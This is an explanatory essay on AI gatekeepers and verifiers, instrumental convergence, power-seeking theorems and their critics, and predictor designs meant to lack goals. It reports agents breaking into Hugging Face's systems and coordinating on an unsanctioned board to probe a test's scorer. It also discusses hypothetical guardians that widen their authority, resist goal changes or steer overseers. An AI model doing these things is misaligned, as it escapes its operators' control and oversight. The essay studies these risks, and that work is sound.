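# Whether AI gatekeepers built as verifiers remove the risk of expanding authority or pass it to the people who run them

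## What an AI gatekeeper is and what its scope consists of

An AI gatekeeper is a system that must approve another AI system's proposed action before that action takes effect. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. Developers cannot reliably predict what a modern AI system will do by inspecting it, and tests cover only the situations the testers thought to try. With a gatekeeper, nobody has to trust the AI that makes the proposals, as long as somebody can check them.

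Designers can give the protective job to two kinds of system. A guardian agent is an AI system that pursues a protective goal by choosing its own actions. A checker compares each proposal with a written rule and accepts or rejects it. Many writers on AI safety expect a system with goals to gather more authority than its makers intended, and much of a checker's appeal is that it has no goal that extra authority would serve. But people write the checker's rule, decide which actions must pass through it and settle what follows a refusal, and they can widen its reach whenever they choose. The relocation claim is that replacing a guardian agent with a checker moves the risk of expanding authority to the people in charge instead of removing it. The claim has no canonical statement. Its arguments about goal-directed machines come from AI safety, and its arguments about institutions and their tools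 come mostly from the study of law, surveillance and public administration.

### The parts of a gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" when it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. A working gatekeeper also needs something to check, a cut-off for approval and a plan for what happens after a refusal.

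Suppose a city has an AI handle its payments. The AI reads invoices, pays builders and caterers, refunds overpaid tax, and picks the day and the account for each transfer. The law forbids the city to pay anyone on a sanctions list, so the city places a gate between the AI and the bank that rejects payments to sanctioned accounts.

The payments AI is the proposer, the system whose actions or plans the gatekeeper checks. It can be fully opaque, because Dalrymple and colleagues make no assumption about how it was built. In their formal version, the proposer is a policy π, a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The gatekeeper receives only the proposer's output, such as a transfer of £40,000 to a certain account on Friday.

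The world model describes the environment, and the verifier uses it to work out what an action would do. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance whether the account number appears on the list. A world model lets it check outcomes, such as whether the money will end up with a sanctioned man who owns the account through his cousin's company. Formally, a world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because some uncertainty can't be given exact odds (economists call this Knightian uncertainty). The city may know from old cases how often a small supplier hides its owner, but where the company register is years out of date, it may be able to give only a range, perhaps 0.2% to 3%.

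The specification is the written rule that defines which outcomes are unacceptable. In the formal version, it is a function ψ that assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. For the city, that number can be the probability that money reaches a sanctioned person. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for narrow properties, such as the sanctions rule, are at level 3. A rule against payments that harm the city's residents would be much harder to write, because people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

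The verifier computes or estimates ψ for a given proposer and world model, either as a single value or as a range. Verifiers have their own scale, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 10, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, but even then the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably obeys the rule inside the model obeys it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each payment is a step and the city's model is wrong with probability at most one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90% after a hundred payments and about 37% after a thousand.

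The threshold turns an estimate into a decision. The formal definition requires the verifier's result to lie in "some permissible set" but doesn't specify what the set contains. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a funding call from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the verifier estimates a bound on the probability that an action or plan will violate the specification, and the system rejects anything for which that probability exceeds a given threshold. If the city sets the threshold at 1%, a cautious verifier uses 3%, the top of the range for the £40,000 transfer, and rejects the transfer. If the threshold is 5%, the same transfer goes through. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer 1% over 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation, so people make the choice from the start.

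The last part is the fallback. A car's controller cannot switch off at speed, so Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. ARIA asks for a "backup" policy that performs less well but satisfies the specification in a wider variety of situations. The city's fallback could be a clerk who reviews each rejected payment by hand. The city could also do nothing after a rejection, in which case a caterer whose surname triggered one would never be paid.

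In the formal definition, the verifier judges a whole policy, whereas the city's gate judges payments one at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues include both in their approach. One of their examples, which is close to the city's gate, is a proposed AI that would screen requests for synthetic DNA and accept a sequence only if its risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

### How a gatekeeper differs from a guardian agent

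A guardian agent for the same city would aim to keep public money away from sanctioned people, with some freedom in how to do so. It might monitor the bank's traffic, ask for access to the procurement office's email, freeze accounts, or send the mayor a draft by-law. Each step would serve the goal, and according to the power-seeking argument, a capable agent would find many more.

The city's verifier only accepts or rejects each payment, and it can satisfy its rule completely. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a specification may not contain an unbounded score for the state of the world, because the pressure to optimise stops only if complete satisfaction is possible. A verifier that rejected every payment would be useless to the city, but it would obey the sanctions rule perfectly, and the rule would give it no reason to read anyone's email.

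Actual proposals don't fit this contrast neatly. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis with which Dalrymple launched ARIA's programme of that name, describes the gatekeeper as "a targeted AI" whose job is to fully understand the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions. It would consist of three AI components, each adapted from a frontier model (one of the most capable general systems). One writes world models and specifications, one searches for proofs, and one trains the system that will act. Dalrymple also hopes that such systems will one day defend humanity against "rogue AIs", which sounds more like a guardian's job than a checker's. The 2025 call is narrower and concentrates on harm that the AI system itself would cause. In ARIA's usage, then, a gatekeeper contains much more than a verifier, and the claim that it has no goals is easiest to defend for the part that does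 the final check.

### Six dimensions of scope

A gatekeeper's scope is what it has authority over. It helps to divide scope into six dimensions, because a gate can grow along one of them while the others stand still, and an observer who watches only the written rule will miss most of the growth. The division is a working one and does not come from the literature on guaranteed safe AI. Applied to the city's gate, it looks like this:

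| Dimension | The gate at its launch | A wider gate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Outgoing payments | Contracts, job offers and grants as well |
| Rules applied | No payment to a sanctioned account | No payment to anyone who owes the city tax |
| Strictness | Rejects above 1% estimated risk | Rejects above 0.1% |
| People bound | The department that runs the payments AI | Every department, then the city's contractors |
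| Consequences | Blocks the payment | Reports the payee to the police, or imposes a fine |
| Duration | One year, then a vote on renewal | No end date |

Only some of these dimensions correspond to a part of the formal definition. The rules are the specification. Strictness depends mostly on the threshold, but a change to the world model can also affect it. For example, if the model puts the ownership risk for long-established firms at 0.1–0.8%, payments to them pass. If the engineers widen that range to 0.1–2%, the gate will reject payments it used to accept, even though the rule and the 1% threshold haven't changed. This is probably the easiest kind of growth for an auditor to overlook.

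Which actions a gatekeeper covers and which people it binds depend on how it is connected to other systems and on the law. Dalrymple and colleagues require the verifier to approve any output of the AI system it guards. That requirement fixes coverage for one system, but not which other systems or human clerks the city later makes subject to the same gatekeeper. The consequences of a blocked output start with the fallback and can extend far beyond it. The city can undo a blocked payment, but a report to the police puts a person's name in another organization's database.

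Duration can refer to two different time limits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system only for a finite period, after which it must pass verification again or operations shut down or move to a safe mode. That limit applies to the proposer, and shortening it makes the gatekeeper more demanding. The duration in the table limits the gatekeeper itself. For example, a city could re-examine its payments AI every week without ever reviewing whether it still wants the gatekeeper.

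Whether scope has grown also depends on the baseline. The natural baseline is the authority the city wrote down when it switched the gate on. Suppose the city's rule blocks "accounts on the current sanctions list" and the national government adds two hundred names. The gate now blocks more people under the same rule. It seems fairest to say that the government's decision has increased the gate's reach but not its authority. If the city itself starts adding names, such as those of firms that have sued it, the rules have clearly widened.

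### Two tests for the source of growth

A gatekeeper's scope can grow from an intrinsic source, the system's own goal-seeking, or from an institutional source, the decisions of the people and bodies that own, run or regulate it. The main institutional source is the operator, meaning the person or body that sets the gatekeeper's specification, threshold and coverage, though a regulator or a court can play the same part.

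A thought experiment can test whether growth in a gatekeeper's scope has an intrinsic source. Suppose the operator changes nothing, so the city's rule, threshold, list and wiring stay as they were on the first day. If scope still grows as the system runs, the cause is in the system. The guardian agent could well fail this test. Given a fixed instruction to keep money from sanctioned people, it might start freezing accounts that nobody asked it to look at. A verifier with fixed code and a fixed rule should pass, since it always returns the same answer to the same proposal.

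The operator of an AI gatekeeper can expand its scope even if the code never changes. For example, the council that runs a gate might extend it to tax debtors within a year. A verifier does not prevent this, and its reliability may even encourage the council, because a gate that causes no trouble is a convenient place to add another rule. Scholars call this gradual growth beyond a system's original purpose function creep.

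If the frozen-operator test finds an intrinsic source, the cause may still be something other than goals. Suppose the world model retrains itself each night on new fraud cases. After a month of heavy fraud, it estimates higher risks and the gate rejects more payments, though the council has made no new decision and the machine has no goals. It makes sense to count the cause of this drift as institutional, because the council authorised the retraining at the beginning. But the test alone cannot distinguish drift from goal-seeking, so an auditor would have to examine what drove the change.

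The tests can also miss a cause that depends on both the agent and the council. A guardian agent might write the council a weekly briefing on the dangers of unchecked grants, choosing examples that help bring grants under its control. If the test freezes the council, the briefings achieve nothing. If it freezes the agent's present behaviour, briefings included, the council seems to widen the scope of its own accord. The growth depends on both the briefings and the council's response to them, so much of the explanation lies with the agent even though the council votes. This problem is smaller for a plain verifier, which does not choose what the council hears, but a long list of rejections can also persuade people, whether or not anyone meant it to.

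If the relocation claim is right, then when a city replaces a guardian agent with a verifier, growth with the operator frozen should fall to zero or close to it, while growth with the system frozen should stay about the same or increase. If growth with the system frozen also fell, the claim would be wrong.

### The change of course at ARIA

ARIA, a research funding agency created by an Act of Parliament, has funded the most prominent attempt to build gatekeepers of this kind through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first plan would have made gatekeepers close to universal.

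In a thesis first published in February 2024, Dalrymple hoped to bring about a global scientific consensus that frontier AI should operate only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He supported this with a simple game-theoretic model of whether rival developers would agree to such a path. Their choice depends on how many years of research the safe path needs and how much of unconstrained AI's economic value it can deliver in the meantime. He put the perception at the time at about 30 years and 3%, which makes cooperation unattractive to everyone. A successful programme would shift perceptions to about 13 years and 6%, which on his assumptions makes cooperation a rational option.

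The next large step was a single award of £18 million for the machine-learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call published that June, set conditions on whoever would hold the results. ARIA wanted these controls on the operator in place before there was a system to operate. For-profit companies could not apply, and universities could not host the work directly. The winner needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions to develop, deploy and release the technology served humanity and society at large.

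ARIA never made the award. Applications closed on 1 October, and on 28 November the agency published an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), in which Dalrymple explained why it had stopped the selection. He said each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that the agency would more likely than not have chosen no team. ARIA moved the money to the programme's open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists the machine-learning area as cancelled.

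In a second retreat, ARIA dropped its plan to fund gatekeeper products for physical systems such as energy networks and moved that effort to cybersecurity. The programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to rapid progress that had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because a gate does nothing about a powerful model that anyone can run without it. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove software and hardware secure.

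In the May 2026 revision of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, Ammann, the programme's new director, wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, chiefly by making formal verification cheap enough for wide use. Ammann keeps the question of who sets the rules on the research agenda, noting that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and asking how those choices can be legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect.

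The revised documents often refer to expanding scope, but they use "scope" in a different sense. Ammann defines it as the kinds of systems that researchers can formally model and verify, so moving from simple programs to power grids or medical devices counts as growth. Expanding the research in this way doesn't give any gatekeeper authority over more payments or people. The programme now aims to bind fewer people than it once did. The 2024 plan described a future in which every developer of powerful AI would have to pass through a gate, while the 2026 plan offers open-source tools to anyone who wants to use them.

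## Why a goal-directed guardian is expected to extend its authority

Nobody expects a proof checker of the kind ARIA now funds to seek more things to check. The argument for expecting a guardian agent to seek more authority is that authority helps with almost any job, including a protective one. The argument applies even if the guardian isn't greedy and its makers gave it a modest and decent goal.

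### The argument in four premises

The general argument goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it play better, so if it learned about the internet, it would have a reason to break into other machines and use them, and nothing in its goal would count against doing so. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his website Self-Aware Systems, puts the argument as advice to the robot that if more resources help it play better chess, it should try to get more.

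The idea is usually called instrumental convergence, a name that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue aims such as staying in operation, keeping their goals and acquiring resources, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He disliked the word "drive" for such aims because it suggests an urge. He noted that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, but doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

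Applied to the city's guardian agent, which aims to keep public money away from sanctioned people, the argument needs four premises:

1. The guardian has a goal about the state of the world.
2. Wider authority makes success more likely.
3. The guardian can obtain wider authority.
4. Nothing in the goal counts against obtaining it.

The first premise distinguishes the guardian from the city's verifier, whose rule covers only its own verdicts. The guardian's goal can fail anywhere, for instance in a grant, a subcontractor's accounts or a payment next year. A trained verifier might still pick up a goal by accident. Designers hope to prevent this through consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor because of the effects its predictions have on the world.

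The second premise holds even if the guardian's goal is narrow. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reasons to gather resources from far beyond, because it could use them to build stronger defences around that space. Similarly, the city's guardian cares only about the treasury, but the threats to the treasury come from banks, company registers and other countries.

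The third premise depends on the guardian's abilities and on how the city connected it. A guardian with no bank credentials can't freeze accounts, though it might persuade a clerk to do it. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to do it, and that rivals of similar power complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. The fourth premise is about what the designers left out. If the city asks for protection from sanctioned payees and never mentions privacy, nothing in the guardian's goal counts against reading everyone's email.

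### Ten channels and the price of one more

To see how the premises combine, suppose public money can reach a sanctioned person through ten channels, such as supplier payments, grants, payroll and tax refunds. Each channel has a 1% yearly chance of harm if nobody watches it, the channels are independent, and the guardian stops all harm in any channel it watches. If the guardian watches k channels, the chance of a year without harm is 0.99^(10 − k).

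| Channels watched | Chance of a year without harm | Gain from one more, in percentage points | Same gain after a cost of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 0.91 | −1.09 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 0.95 | −1.05 |
| 5 | 95.1% | 0.96 | −1.04 |
| 9 | 99.0% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 100% | none | none |

A guardian that maximises the chance of a harmless year will expand from four channels to five, and continue until it watches all ten. Each added channel raises that chance slightly more than the last, because preventing one failure helps more when fewer others can still cause harm. If the guardian is penalised two points for each added channel, each step is a net loss of about one point, so it stays at four.

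The cost has this effect only if it is part of the guardian's own goal. Surveillance reduces residents' privacy and costs the council money from the first day, but a goal that mentions only sanctioned people leaves both out. Someone has to add the cost to the goal and set it at the right size. If each unwatched channel carries a 3% risk instead of 1%, going from four channels to five adds about 2.6 points, so the guardian expands despite the penalty. A real crime wave would cause this expansion, and so would a world model that overestimated crime.

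When the cost of a channel is close to its gain, the guardian's choice can depend on how far ahead it plans. At a cost of 0.96 points per channel, a guardian with four channels that looks one step ahead will stop, because the fifth adds only 0.95. A guardian that plans the whole expansion will continue, because the six remaining channels together add 5.85 points and cost 5.76. An auditor who tested only how the guardian weighed single requests would find nothing wrong.

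The guardian also has a reason to keep adding sensors after the calculation ends at ten. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. Similarly, if every watched channel still has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, a second set of sensors on one channel reduces the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, so installing it still helps. Dalrymple and colleagues' ban on unbounded scores works for a rule about verdicts, but an agent with a goal about the world can nearly always become a little surer that it has met that goal, even when the goal is bounded.

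Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) model an agent that moves resources between regions of a universe. As the philosopher David Thorstad restates their theorem, suppose the difference between a region's best and worst states is worth at most c to the agent. If the agent can gain more than c elsewhere by extracting that region's resources, every optimal strategy extracts them. The fourth premise can therefore be weaker than it looks, because the argument still works when something in the goal counts against expansion, as long as it counts for less than the gain. Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the designers choose how much weight each region gets. If they heavily weight the region where people live, the same theorem implies that the agent moves resources into it.

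### What the theorem about optimal policies proves

The best-known mathematical result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which reached its final published form in 2021. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible. The power of a state is the agent's average ability to do well from there:

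POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of following the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

The main results rest on counting how many ways of assigning rewards favor each choice. Suppose a very patient agent must choose between a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and a room with two states, where it can stay in either one forever. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and the agent does better in the room in the other four. If the room had a hundred states, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one of every 101 assignments.

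Suppose the futures open to an agent after one move include a copy of the futures open after another, possibly with the states relabelled. Then the first move leads to at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards, whatever the discount rate. "Most" here means that more rearrangements favour the first move than the second. The first move also tends to be optimal if no third move leads to states reachable through either of them. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents generally avoid shutdown. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

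An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that a move leading to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small example with random rewards, a move to a state with power 2/3 is more likely to be optimal than a move to a state with power 3/4.

The theorem suggests that access to another channel is attractive to a guardian that is free to ignore it, since optional access adds futures without removing any. We can infer much less from it about an extension that comes with a duty to watch. The council also wrote the goal of the city's guardian for a purpose, rather than picking a reward function by shuffling rewards among states, and the critics start from this difference.

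### What the critics dispute

Thorstad calls the missing assumption designer neutrality. A count over all rearrangements of the rewards is informative about real systems only if designers could easily have ended up with any of them. He also shows that the count is easily reversed by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten arrangements out of twelve, so most agents should go there and stay. Either sophisticated agents would recognize that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what they do, or designers can fix the problem by adding Dreamland.

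In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes a different approach to staying neutral about goals. He gives an imaginary agent random desires over a finite set of possible worlds and asks which choices instrumental rationality then favours. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including resource acquisition. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

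The biases can be small. Suppose the agent chooses among two options that each lead to a certain outcome and a third that is an even gamble between two other outcomes. If its desires for the outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution, each certain option is best about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%, because the gamble's value is an average of two desires and averages are less often extreme. Two of the biases can also conflict. When a reader asked about actions that open up further choices, Gallow answered that the agent is somewhat biased towards them because more plans begin that way, and somewhat biased against them because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

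These results weaken the argument about AI in general more than the argument about guardians. Gallow's agent values every possible world independently, so we can't infer from its dislike of one theft of public money whether it dislikes another. The city's guardian dislikes all such thefts, because the city built it to. Watching a fifth channel makes that whole group of outcomes less likely, which is all the ten-channel calculation requires. Watching the channel also leaves less to chance and gives the guardian more to choose from later, so for a guardian the two biases may well favor the same action.

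Thorstad's other objection is harder to avoid. Bostrom infers that agents will pursue power from the claim that it would help them reach their goals, and Thorstad thinks this step needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is stronger still, and he argues that none of the theorems he examines supports it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

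A city can accept the point about catastrophe and still have a problem, because a guardian that reads the procurement office's email and then asks for the grants system has expanded its scope without coming near to disempowering humanity. Whether a guardian would do this depends mainly on the fourth premise, that is, on whether it has anything like Thorstad's scruples about the bank. Thorstad points to evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, and he thinks it odd to model an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. Bostrom would answer that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent may understand that the council would object and not care. Both positions seem coherent, and theorems about optimal policies cannot settle the disagreement, which is about what training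 actually instills in a system.

Critics also dispute whether a guardian would resist attempts to cut back its authority. Omohundro's chess robot should resist a change of goal, since with a new goal it would play less chess, and Gallow's second bias supports the same conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a guardian could expand its authority while it had its current goal and still have no reason to stop the council from rewriting that goal. This would make expansion less dangerous for the city, since much of the danger comes from its being hard to undo.

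### The AI Nanny and the Sysop

Two proposals for guardians go much further than anything a city would build. In the early 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched the Sysop scenario as one thing a superintelligence with reliably humane goals might choose to do. The Sysop would be something like an operating system for the physical world. People could do what they liked with their own share of matter and energy, but the system would not carry out an action that violated someone else's rights. It would resemble a gatekeeper for everything. Because it would cover every action and every person from the start, its authority could expand only through its rules, how strictly it applied them, and the consequences for breaking them. Its safety would depend on its goals being right, since nobody could overrule it.

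Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought nobody knew how to build a system with such reliable goals, so he proposed a cruder one with limits. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a massive number of robots. A 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, develops the idea. The Nanny would delay the Singularity, a runaway advance of technology driven by superhuman machines, while people worked out how to make it go well. Goertzel called the prospect odious but thought the alternatives were worse.

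Goertzel would give the Nanny several goals meant to restrain it, and we can check each against the four premises. One is a strong inhibition against changing its own goals. This guards against a system that drifts into tyranny for its own sake, which Goertzel thinks unlikely anyway, because he regards corruption by power as a fact about human psychology. But the power-seeking argument is about a system whose goals stay the same. The chess robot breaks into computers because it still has its chess goal. A second inhibition, against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, bears on the third premise. It would restrain a weak guardian more than the Nanny, which starts out with surveillance and robots almost everywhere.

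Another goal, however, gives the Nanny written permission to expand its authority. The Nanny must block any new technology that would threaten the rest of its programme, which includes helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it decides for itself what counts as a threat. Strong encryption might qualify because it would hide some activity from the Nanny's surveillance. So might a rival AI, or perhaps a factory that used up scarce materials.

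Goertzel's most promising limit is a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. In the ten-channel example, it would heavily penalize unpopular extensions but not popular ones. After a serious attack, most people might well want all ten channels watched, including the one that mostly affects a minority. The Nanny would also have to estimate what people would think if they knew, and they would have few ways to check its estimate. Goertzel adds a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, but concedes that it could misread that mandate too.

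The clearest limit is that the Nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But somebody has to build that AI while the Nanny is holding back dangerous technology. Goertzel says that if people hadn't solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. In that case people would extend the Nanny's time in control, without any goal-seeking by the machine. To address the worry that the builders might install a secret override for themselves, he recommends an open, international and democratic process, which would limit the operators but not the machine.

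Goertzel read Omohundro's argument about drives as mainly evolutionary, so he thought it would apply to an AI competing for survival with others of similar power, but not to the Nanny, which would have no such competitors. This seems wrong. The chess robot would have a use for more computers even without a rival, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without competitors would still have reasons to acquire resources without limit. The Nanny would also have to keep rivals from emerging, because Goertzel makes maintaining its superiority for 200 years part of its goals.

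The wiki page *Nanny AI* summarises a broader objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building an AI with reliably friendly goals. The limits above seem to support this. Each one is a goal that somebody has to define correctly, and the hardest words to define, such as "threaten", "oppose" and "misinterpreting", determine how far the Nanny may go.

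### Agents that left their tasks in 2026

Recent events give the third premise more support than it had when Omohundro and Bostrom wrote. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. The agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

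"Scope" in these reports means what an agent may do, whereas a gatekeeper's scope is what it has authority over. The agents in the July incident used access that nobody had given them, but they gained no authority over what Hugging Face's engineers could do the next day. A guardian that extends its authority changes what other people need permission for, and the change lasts after the task that prompted it.

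The motive METR described also differs from a guardian's. Learning how a scorer works helps an agent only until the test ends, whereas the city's guardian would have a reason to keep each new channel for as long as it had its goal. The incident still shows that agents can obtain access their makers meant to deny them, and that agents don't automatically give their makers' limits enough weight. It doesn't show whether an agent with a protective goal would go on collecting authority while its operator changed nothing. A direct test would give an agent such a goal, hold its instructions fixed, offer it further channels that require different amounts of resources, and record the amount at which it stopped asking.

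## What a verifier leaves out, and how goal-seeking can return

The city could run the same test on its verifier, but there would be nothing to record, because a verifier has no way to request another channel. It also has no goal that another channel would serve. This matters more, because engineers could easily add a way to make requests.

### The premise that fails for a proof checker

The simplest verifier is a proof checker. The proposer, or a separate program that searches for proofs, supplies a payment along with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the checker checks each line of the proof. Mathematically, the checker is a fixed function V(a, m, ψ) that takes a proposal a, a world model m and a specification ψ, and returns accept or reject.

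The argument that a guardian will extend its authority assumes that it has a goal about the state of the world, and V has no such goal. The specification can mention the future, for instance the probability that this payment will end up with a sanctioned man, but V only evaluates that probability. It doesn't compare the futures that different verdicts would lead to, as the guardian does when it decides whether to watch a fifth channel. The premise that wider authority makes success more likely therefore doesn't apply to V. A proof checker has done its whole job if every verdict follows from its inputs, whether it sees ten payments or ten thousand.

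Verdicts still have effects. A caterer may close after the gate rejects its invoices, and the proposer may learn to send payments in a form that passes. These effects play no part in computing the next verdict, so a proof checker can change a great deal in the city without steering it toward any particular outcome.

This holds only for V. The AI components in ARIA's original plan that write world models and search for proofs choose among many possible outputs, so they could in principle have aims of their own. The checker limits what a scheming proof-searcher could do, because it rejects invalid proofs no matter what wrote them. It offers much less protection against a bad world model. If the model leaves out the cousin's company, a valid proof can conclude that the money is safe when it isn't.

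Proof checking also suits few of the city's questions. A program can prove that an account number is not on a list, but to judge whether a family firm is a front for someone else, the city would need a checker that has learned from data how to weigh patchy evidence. Training can give a system goals that nobody intended, so it is less clear that the first premise fails for a learned checker.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

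The fullest proposal for a learned checker without goals is Scientist AI, from a group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness. They therefore design Scientist AI to have no goals and very few means to act. It only answers questions with probabilities.

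In their account, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its trainers count one class twice as heavily as another. Compliance departments have a reason to do that, because missing a sanctions case is worse than raising a false alarm. On this account, the city should train its checker only for accuracy and then set a cautious threshold, which people can see and debate.

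*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the proposal. Its predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the probability reached by starting with broad, neutral assumptions about how the world works and updating them on a fixed set of data. Each consistent question has only one such probability, so a perfectly trained predictor can give only one answer.

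Ordinary language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and then by earning approval from the people who rate their answers. Scientist AI would learn from the same writing in a different form. If a supplier's website states that the firm has no foreign owners, the training data would record that the website stated this on a certain date. Whether the statement is true would be a hidden variable, whose probability the predictor must estimate from the rest of the data. Training would therefore reward the predictor for explaining why people write what they write, rather than for imitating them.

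*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio directs research, centres its safety case on a different design choice, consequence invariance. This rules out any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for what its predictions bring about, whether those consequences have already happened or are only forecast. The predictor can still forecast consequences, such as what a blocked payment would do to a caterer. Training can correct that forecast, as long as the correction depends on the forecast's distance from the posterior and not on whether anyone likes the result.

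The formal definition uses a shuffle σ, which relabels possible futures but leaves the past and every probability in the starting assumptions unchanged. For instance, it might swap heads and tails in every coin toss after today. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its probabilities stay the same when any such shuffle is applied to both question and answer, so that Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx). A training process is invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled version alike. The Bayesian posterior is invariant, but a half-trained network almost certainly isn't, because its errors differ between futures that a shuffle would swap. The requirement therefore applies to the training process and not to each network along the way. Bengio and colleagues concede that invariance is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave open how the formal version relates to the plain ban on rewarding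 consequences.

### A random walk that predictions can push

A small example from the 2026 paper shows what the definition excludes. A marker moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces a probability q that the next step goes right. If q is between 1/4 and 3/4, the announcement causes the marker to go right with probability q. Every announcement in that range is perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't distinguish a neutral predictor from one that steers the marker.

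Suppose a predictor announces a 0.75 chance of a step right when the marker is below +5 and a 0.25 chance when it is above. A marker that starts at zero drifts right by half a step per move and reaches +5 after ten moves on average. The predictor's forecasts steer the marker there even though every forecast is accurate.

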